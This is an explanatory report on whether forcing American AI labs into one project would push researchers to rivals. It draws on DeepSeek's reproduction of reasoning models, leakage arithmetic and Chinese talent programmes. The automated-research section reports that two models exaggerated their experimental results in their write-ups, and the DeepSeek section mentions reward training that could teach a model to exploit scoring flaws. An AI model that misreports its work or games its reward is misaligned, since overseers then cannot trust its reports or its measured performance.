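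A group can also start from an existing open model. In 2025 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that publishes its models, took one from the Chinese lab Zhipu and improved its reasoning by training it further on 512 chips for two months. This used at most about 10^24 operations, or a five-hundredth of the illustrative run. A departing researcher who specialised in this later stage of training could be useful to such a group within weeks. The result depends on the quality of the original model, and open models trail the best closed ones. A government could stop American companies from releasing more open models, but it could not recall files already downloaded or stop Chinese labs from publishing new ones.

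The third option is to train a model less capable than those at the frontier. A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 29 days, and renting them would cost about $1.4 million. That is enough to train a good small model or a specialised one, such as a model that searches for software flaws. So many universities and companies have a thousand chips that no government could supervise them all closely. But a group training such a model adds to the risk of misuse more than it shortens a national lead, because it is not competing at the frontier.

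The last option, joining an organisation that already has the chips, worries governments most because it requires no new money or waiting. The first such organisation might be Meta, an American company that merger plans usually leave out. It has a million chips and often pays very high salaries. If Meta stayed independent, it could hire many of the people who refused to join the single project. This would keep their knowledge in the country but leave the government with a strong private competitor, which officials might prefer to losing the researchers abroad. If Meta had to merge as well, nearly all the remaining employers with frontier compute would be foreign.

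The United States can act against foreign rivals by restricting chips through export controls, or by restricting researchers in ways that courts treat with suspicion. But export controls work slowly, and a Chinese company that already has tens of thousands of chips could immediately use a secret that gives a threefold improvement.

### Automated research

All this assumes that people who know how to use chips are scarce. Automation could change that and weaken researchers' ability to resist a merger. jhallard, who calls this the "shrinking leverage window", expects support, operations and finance jobs to be automated first, then software engineering. It is an open question whether models can replace the core researchers, and the last 50 people at a lab might keep their bargaining power indefinitely.

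The labs report rapid progress in automating AI research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of a smaller model's training with only loose instructions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could do the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. However, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in that family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

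Models have done much worse when asked for a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human method they had not seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

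Prime Intellect found much the same when it let models do research without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined components similar to published ones.

On this evidence, a forced merger in 2026 could lose many engineers without much harm, because models can do a growing part of their work. Losing the people who invent new methods would still hurt it, and they also have the most job offers. These findings may not hold for long. Epoch AI's two main subjects were already out of date by November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described a model that had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If models of that kind learn to invent training methods, the single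 project could lose almost anyone and continue.

Automation would also leave fewer people who know how the whole project works. A leak would then be less likely but more serious, because each of 50 remaining researchers would know a larger share of what matters than any of the original 2,000 did.

The same models would let a small team outside the project do more work. Twenty leavers who each supervised enough AI agents to do the work of five people would have the output of a hundred. They could write a training system from memory in much less time than Meta or xAI needed. But they would not have any more chips, and 10,000 chips can run only a limited number of experiments, however many agents the team has. The agents also need chips to run. Abundant skilled labour therefore makes a large stock of chips more valuable, which favours the single project and its biggest foreign rivals over a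 startup.

The team would also need permission to use the best models, and after a merger the government would decide who got it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that after the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public when OpenAI offered its next model to selected partners late that month. Companies also cut off each other's access. jhallard cites reports that xAI's engineers were using Claude to write software until Anthropic stopped them. Departing researchers without access would have to work with open models, the best of which scores about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2.

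Some researchers told Axios that they see a narrowing window to earn a premium for their expertise before AI takes over more of the work. A researcher who believes this has a reason to accept a good outside offer soon. If a government talked openly for a year about merging the labs before it acted, it would strengthen that reason and might lose some of the people it most wanted before it had a project for them.

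## How DeepSeek and others reproduced reasoning models within months

A researcher who joins a company with plenty of chips adds little if the company was about to work out the same methods by itself. The best-documented case of rivals doing this is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and explained its method.

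Nothing public suggests that anyone from OpenAI helped DeepSeek, and a researcher who moved there on the day of OpenAI's announcement would probably have saved it a month at most. But OpenAI had publicly said that the method worked. If a merged project announced nothing, its rivals could remain unsure for longer about what worked, and each researcher who left the project would then be worth more to them.

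### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A language model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and it can use what it has already written when choosing the next fragment. It therefore does better on hard problems if it writes out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Google researchers published this finding in 2022, and OpenAI then trained a model to produce better chains.

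OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's previous model solved about one in ten. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought from an early version of o1, so competitors could see what successful reasoning looked like.

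OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the model's size or the computing power it had used. It showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. A rival with millions of the raw chains could have trained its own model to imitate them without knowing how OpenAI had produced them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, mostly Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which used no human examples of reasoning.

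At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. The problems had answers that a program could check, such as a number or a piece of working code. An algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published before o1 came out, then compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts. If 12 of the 16 had been correct, each would have got only +0.58, so the model learns most from rare successes. This example leaves out the reward DeepSeek also gave for using the right layout. The usual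 algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out, and GRPO saves compute by doing without one.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to revisit its mistakes, often after writing "wait", although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

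DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with a longer procedure:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained on all of them.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and in the last 400 it also rewarded helpful answers to general requests. More of this would have taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

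The result scored about as well as o1:

| Test | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, first attempt | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH, competition problems | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 89th percentile | 96th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The comparison flatters R1 a little, because OpenAI had improved o1 by December. Each company also ran its own tests, under somewhat different conditions.

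### What R1 cost, and the copies that followed

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates in a footnote that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of a very rough guess for o1. At the efficiency assumed in the previous section, a thousand H100 chips could train R1 in just under four months.

The financial cost is more disputed. DeepSeek's famous figure of about $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek later said that the reasoning training itself cost about $294,000. Adding reasoning was therefore cheap for a company that already had a model as good as V3, but very few companies had one.

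Smaller copies spread quickly because DeepSeek published both the weights and the training method. It released several itself, made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Within days, a group at Berkeley had used R1-Zero's approach to teach a small model a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. A Stanford group trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat the early version of o1 on the AIME. These groups spent little because other companies had already paid to train the models they started from.

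Other large labs developed reasoning models without R1. Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot released one on the same day as DeepSeek. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, release dates greatly overstate how long competitors took to work out the method.

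### How far behind the followers are in 2026

R1 came out when open-weight models were unusually close to closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had since grown. It put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, whose questions developers can prepare for.

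CAISI (2026), the American government's test centre for AI, found the same pattern in April 2026. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American ones that were only two months old. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent in one mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

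Other estimates are lower. DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper that it trailed by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). All these figures briefly seemed obsolete. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results at hacking. Kimi K3 took full control of a target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI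 had earlier put the gap for open models at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is still the best single figure, because DeepSeek could not have prepared for some of CAISI's tests, but it predates the newest models on both sides.

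A lag like this reflects differences in chips, data and experience as well as methods. Every serious lab has known how to train reasoning models since January 2025, yet the gap did not close. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leading labs would keep improving in that time. A departing researcher could therefore help a Chinese lab close only part of the eight-month lag.

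### How the method reached DeepSeek

Most of what DeepSeek needed was in published papers. OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017, Google researchers had published the work on chains of thought, and DeepSeek had its own algorithm, simpler than PPO, months before o1 appeared. In this respect DeepSeek was like the countries in Kemp's centrifuge study, which worked alone but had plenty of published research to draw on.

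The news that the method worked was probably the most valuable thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI. In 2024 researchers were trying several ways to improve reasoning, including grading every step and searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success. OpenAI's announcement pointed to reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and its charts showed that results improved as more computing power went into it. This gave companies that had doubted the approach a good reason to commit their chips to it.

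Something similar had happened in biology. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first gave only an outline of how it worked. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI notes that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. The outline and the news that AlphaFold 2 worked were enough for the team to reach most of its accuracy, and the missing details presumably account for some of the gap.

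Distillation also contributed, though it is hard to say how much. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge, but they deny deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy, and R1-Zero improved by learning from its own attempts. Distillation therefore explains V3's general knowledge better than it explains R1's reasoning.

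Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has since grown in scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to make its small copies of R1. It guesses that distillation can make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power. Distilled models tend to do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks, and a lab can refuse to sell access to its best models. But a company can distil a rival's model without hiring any of the rival's staff.

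### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek might also have hired people who already knew the method. Zegart and Johnston, of the Hoover Institution and Stanford, traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five major papers. Of the 201 whose past or present employers and universities they found, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been at an American one, 31 of them for just one year.

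A June update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers were known, 145 (53.5 per cent) had never been at an institution outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 80 with some American experience were the most cited group.

These figures seem to show that China can train such researchers at home, but the 31 people who worked on every paper look more international. Only 10 of them had never left China, so as many as 21 may have studied or worked abroad.

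Both studies depend on a database that assigns papers to people by name, and some of its matches look wrong. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved back and forth between China and America, although his known career was in China. Other authors appear to work at Boston Children's Hospital and a company called Health First. The study also says that Peiyi Wang, who helped lead R1-Zero, moved to America and stayed. By contrast, College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, a blog post based on individual searches, found that every core R1 contributor it could trace had studied in China, though one had visited Stanford. If the database often confuses people with the same name, the true proportion who never left China may be higher than 53.5 per cent.

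Neither study identifies anyone who moved from OpenAI to DeepSeek. A year at an American university can teach a student a lot about doing research, but it would not have taught them how OpenAI trained o1. The studies provide more evidence about the supply of skilled people, which state recruitment can increase, than about leaks of any lab's secrets.

DeepSeek could have built R1 using only public papers, its own experiments and OpenAI's announcement. This does not rule out an unreported private conversation.

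### Calculating marginal leakage

Marginal leakage, the time a rival gains from departures, depends on three dates. Let R be the month in which the rival would have the method anyway, L the month in which it would have it with a leaver's help, and C the month in which it has the chips to use it. The rival needs both the method and the chips, so it can start only when the later of the two arrives. The gain is therefore:

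max(R, C) − max(L, C)

Suppose that a rival would work out a method in month 6, or learn it from a leaver in month 3:

| Chips arrive (C) | Start without the leaver | Start with the leaver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 3 | 3 months |
| Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 5 | 1 month |
| Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |

The training run takes the same time in either case, so it does not affect the gain. In the last row, where the chips arrive late, a government could let the researcher leave without losing any time on this method.

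For R1, month 0 is September 2024. C has to include a good enough base model as well as chips, so it was about three and a half months, when DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek had shown a smaller reasoning model in November, after a little over two months. If it knew all it needed by November, R was earlier than C, and a leaver who explained everything in September would have saved it no time. If DeepSeek was still working out important details until it released R1, R was a little over four months, and the leaver would have saved it about three weeks. Both estimates assume that the leaver could not also have helped DeepSeek finish V3 sooner, though an experienced OpenAI engineer might well have done so.

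Nobody knows R in advance, and using a best guess for it tends to understate the risk. Suppose a rival's chips arrive in month 8, and it is equally likely to work out a method on its own in month 6 or month 18. The average is month 12, which suggests that a leaver who could explain the method by month 8 would save the rival four months. But the leaver would save nothing in the first case and ten months in the second, so the average saving is five months. Most of the danger comes from methods that a rival might take a very long time to find.

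### Why some secrets may last longer

R1 may be a misleading example because OpenAI had announced that the method existed. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before the announcement. A researcher who left in between could have told a rival about an approach it had no particular reason to try, which might have saved the rival many months.

Labs also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying its most valuable papers on generative AI by six months in 2025. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to release its own. A rival in 2026 therefore has less published information about the leading American models than DeepSeek had in 2024, though Chinese labs still publish a good deal.

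There are few direct estimates of how long an algorithmic secret lasts, partly because outsiders don't know about the secrets that have lasted. Competitors reproduced reasoning models two to four months after the first was announced, but people study that case because the method spread so fast. The lag between rival models is also a poor measure, since a rival can reach the same score by another method. The steps labs take to protect their secrets may be a better guide. DeepMind pays for noncompetes of six to twelve months, which it probably wouldn't do if its researchers' knowledge were worthless after three. A reasonable guess is that an important unannounced method stays secret for six months to a year, and a few might last much longer.

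A departing researcher also brings knowledge of many small choices that can decide whether the big idea works. Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at 0.95, the usual default, but came close when they changed the setting to 1.0. A team that tried only the default might have dropped PPO for good, and somebody who had already made that mistake could have warned them in one sentence. A large training run involves hundreds of such settings, and few appear in papers.

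jhallard argues that there is no fixed recipe for a frontier model, and that the expertise is spread over specialists in areas such as network design, reinforcement learning and numerical errors. OpenAI's early bet on reasoning still showed in its lead on mathematics and science tests in early 2026, by jhallard's account, more than a year after R1 had made the basic method public. If so, the method itself was only a small part of OpenAI's advantage. Epoch AI's figures support this indirectly. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere.

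The time a rival saves by learning a set of methods from a departing researcher depends on whether it would otherwise have studied them all at once or one after another. Suppose that a new model needs four methods, which would take a rival two, three, four and nine months to work out. A rival with enough chips to study all four at once would finish in nine months. A researcher who knew only the three easier methods would save it no time, but one who knew only the hardest would save it five months. A rival with few chips might have to study the methods one after another, which would take 18 months, and the researcher who knew the three easier ones would then save it nine. Poorer labs therefore have more to gain from an experienced researcher's knowledge, provided they can still afford the final training run.

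### A merger that stopped publication

A forced merger could make rivals much slower to find new methods on their own. The single project might publish no papers and announce no results. It might also sell no access to its models, so rivals could not distil them. But it could not stop Chinese labs or foreign universities from publishing, so R would rise, but not without limit.

Suppose secrecy raised R from 6 months to 12, while L stayed at 3 and C at 5. Without a leaver, the rival would start in month 12 rather than month 6. With one, it would start in month 5 under either policy. Under secrecy, a departure would therefore bring the rival's start forward by seven months instead of one.

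That is a reason to worry more about each resignation, but it does not make secrecy a mistake. If the chance of a damaging departure were 10 per cent under the open policy, the rival would start on average in month 5.9. Under secrecy, the rival would start earlier on average only if the chance of such a departure were above about 87 per cent. Some researchers who like to publish would quit over the rules, but probably not enough to reverse the result. Secrecy could do more harm by slowing the project's own work, since its staff would no longer get comments and corrections from outside researchers.

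## China's recruitment of researchers from abroad

Some Chinese companies recruit from American labs, though DeepSeek seems to have built R1 without hiring anyone from OpenAI. China's government has been paying scientists abroad to come home since the 1990s, and nearly everyone who accepts is of Chinese origin. China's share of the world's top AI researchers has risen sharply since 2022, but mainly because more of them study in China and stay there. The researchers most likely to leave for China after a forced merger are therefore those who already have ties to it, especially if the project's security rules drive them out.

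### Thousand Talents, Qiming and the K visa

A talent programme is a state scheme that recruits scientists from abroad with money, posts, laboratories or visas. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started one in 1994 for scientists under 45. In 2008 a Communist Party body launched the much larger Thousand Talents Plan, which aimed to bring back 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). US Senate investigators reported that it had recruited about 7,000 people by 2017.

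Young Thousand Talents, a branch for younger scientists, took its first recruits in 2011 and had 3,535 according to that table. Recruits had to be under 40, with at least three years of research after their doctorates. Each received a tax-free 500,000 yuan (about $73,000) and a grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*.

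In return, the younger recruits had to work in China full time. The main plan often allowed or even encouraged people to keep their American posts, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). American investigators worried more about these part-time recruits. A scientist with a laboratory in each country can pass results between them for years, while one who resigns takes only what she knows when she leaves.

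Prosecutors said that Wuhan University of Technology offered Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. He was to train its young researchers, apply for patents and publish articles in its name. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to the government about the arrangement and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of spying. He now directs a research institute in Shenzhen, according to *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026).

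The prosecutions made joining Thousand Talents risky, and Beijing stopped advertising it. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Qiming, a programme under the industry ministry, had replaced it. Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, and it recruited in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. China does not publish the names of Qiming's recruits, so outsiders cannot count them as they did with the earlier programme.

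The K visa, which China introduced in October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer, but it comes with no salary or laboratory. Its appeal to top non-Chinese researchers is still unproven, according to *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

### Who accepts, and how they do afterwards

Yanbo Wang of the University of Hong Kong and Dongbo Shi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University surveyed 339 scientists who had accepted a Young Thousand Talents offer and 73 who had declined one and stayed abroad. Before returning, the recruits were good but, as a group, below the top category, according to *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing* (2023). Back in China they published more, in journals of every quality, largely because they had more funding and bigger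 teams. Nearly all the recruits were Chinese, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

More recent returnees look stronger. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who tracked authors in leading chemistry, physics and life-science journals. They counted a scientist with a Chinese name as a returnee when the address on her papers changed from another country to China. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the total came from the United States. Over that period, the stronger half of US-based Chinese scientists became about three percentage points more likely to return, relative to the weaker half.

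Chemists who went back later did better than similar colleagues who stayed in America, but life scientists did worse. The citation scores of scientists already in China rose by about 8 per cent in the year of their first joint paper with a returnee and 15 per cent three years later. This fits Collins's finding that know-how about lasers spread through working contact, though better scientists may also find it easier to attract a returnee as a partner. The study did not cover computer science.

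Researchers recruited from abroad seldom move to institutions they don't already know. Gao Huajian, an eminent researcher in mechanics, and others like him had worked with Chinese institutions for years before they moved, some of them in dual appointments, according to CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*. Much of what they knew had presumably already reached China by then. AI labs don't let their staff do that kind of outside work, so a resignation could release more knowledge at once.

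### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft on China's behalf, but many of its cases involved scientists who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department closed the initiative in February 2022 after complaints of racial profiling.

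In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many scientists the China Initiative drove away. They searched a large database of papers for researchers of Chinese descent, inferred from their names, who had begun their careers at American institutions and later gave an address abroad. They found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about half in 2010 to two-thirds in 2021.

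The researchers also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Far more people thought about leaving than left, as with the AI employees who signed letters in 2026.

The 75 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of the prosecutions. Departures were already rising before 2018, the pandemic disrupted travel and visas from 2020, and Chinese universities were making better offers throughout. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller change among students. As tensions grew, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in America, and those who did were 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose another English-speaking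 country over China.

An even larger share of AI researchers stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The period covered most of the China Initiative and all of the pandemic. With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent, a small minority even at the top of that range.

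However, the ten who went to China were unusually productive. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

### What the AI figures count

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, repeated an older survey of NeurIPS authors in September 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, and the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The study's other figures suggest an explanation other than researchers moving from America to China.

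| Share of top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those, now work in China | 57% | 69% |
| First degree in China and work there (first row × second row) | 26% | 39% |
| Everyone working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in China with a first degree from elsewhere | About 1% | About 1% |

People who took their first degree in China account for nearly all of the rise. About half of it came from more of them being among the conference's authors, and the other half from more of them working in China. People working in China with a first degree from elsewhere remained about 1% of the whole sample, or roughly 100 people, and some of them must be Chinese nationals who went abroad for university.

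Ma and Yang also report that 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every researcher with an American first degree who works in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. About 42 per cent of the top AI researchers in America now have Chinese first degrees, so the current ratio implies about 1,500 of them there and about 50 researchers with American first degrees in China. The ratio is based on where people work now, regardless of when they moved, so it does not mean that 30 researchers leave China for each American who arrives. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that China was struggling to recruit foreigners, and 50 people in a sample of more than 10,000 is consistent with that.

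The study's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China can cause the same confusion. It appears to be the number who took first degrees in China minus the number who work there now, since the percentages give almost exactly that result. Many of the researchers who left did so long before 2025. China can therefore have a large net loss and still employ more top researchers than America.

Other counts differ because they cover different people. The Economist found that half of the presenters at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The research analytics company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Its count includes many researchers who will never publish at NeurIPS.

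All these counts probably understate America's strength at the frontier, because they depend on publication. The sample includes a doctoral student in Beijing with one accepted paper but not an OpenAI researcher who publishes nothing. Authors report their own careers on the conference's website (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Peking University has overtaken Google as the leading employer in the sample since 2022, which may be partly because Google decided to publish less.

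Carnegie's figures also don't distinguish people who never left China from those who went abroad and returned. The study of DeepSeek's staff does, and it found that slightly more than half had never worked or studied outside China. The Hoover Institution also reports that 13 had spent at least five years in the United States, most of whom returned. This is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers in the United States go home, because the sample includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company.

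America is making it harder for the next group of foreign researchers to come. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), applications from abroad for American doctorates starting in 2026 fell by 21 per cent, and the Department of Homeland Security has announced a $100,000 fee for foreign graduates who want to stay and work for one to three years. A future merged project might miss out on more researchers who never come to America than it loses through resignations.

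### People who moved from American labs

Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, joined Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, moved to ByteDance early that year to lead research on its models. Senior people rarely explain such moves in public, so most stated reasons come from recruiters and students. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that people could now work at the frontier in China too. Others mention family, schools and safety, or doubts about getting a long-term American visa, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report.

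Pay can attract researchers to China or deter them. Packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at big Chinese technology companies, according to Skillen in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Recruiters told the Financial Times that lower taxes and living costs can still leave some people better off in China. The best-paid specialists there receive about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That would tempt a researcher on a civil service salary, but not one whom Meta was willing to pay tens of millions of dollars.

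A recruiter quoted in the same article said that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to train large models from scratch. A departing researcher would need to join one of them to make full use of her frontier knowledge. That knowledge might then spread to other companies as staff change jobs. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

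The available rates give a rough estimate of how many people a merger might send to China. Suppose the merged project has 2,000 researchers. The Economist found that 15 per cent of those credited on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, and the share among top AI researchers in America is about 42 per cent, so the project might have 300 to 840 researchers who had studied in China. If 10 per cent of them left for China over six years, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 5 to 14 would leave each year without any merger. A 75 per cent rise would add 4 to 11 a year.

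That is fewer than the 20 people in the first section's illustration, but they would leave every year, and for a country whose labs have chips and a reason to hire them. The estimate also assumes that the project treats them about as badly as the China Initiative treated scientists. If it excluded foreign nationals altogether, hundreds of people might lose their work in one week, much as Qian Xuesen lost his in 1950. Unlike him, they would have a choice of employers in China.

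### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song's career is a good test of what one recruit can do, because he worked for two rivals of his former employer, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He was a senior researcher at TSMC and left in 2009 after it passed him over for promotion. He then taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011.

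Samsung was then behind TSMC, but in early 2015 it began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips with a new kind of transistor, some months before TSMC could do the equivalent. TSMC had sued Liang in 2011. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but Samsung's phones already contained chips made with the new process.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019 and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign over the appointment of a vice chairman, but he stayed. He wrote in his letter that he and about 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in three years, which he said would take most companies ten or more, though he had good reason to make his contribution sound large.

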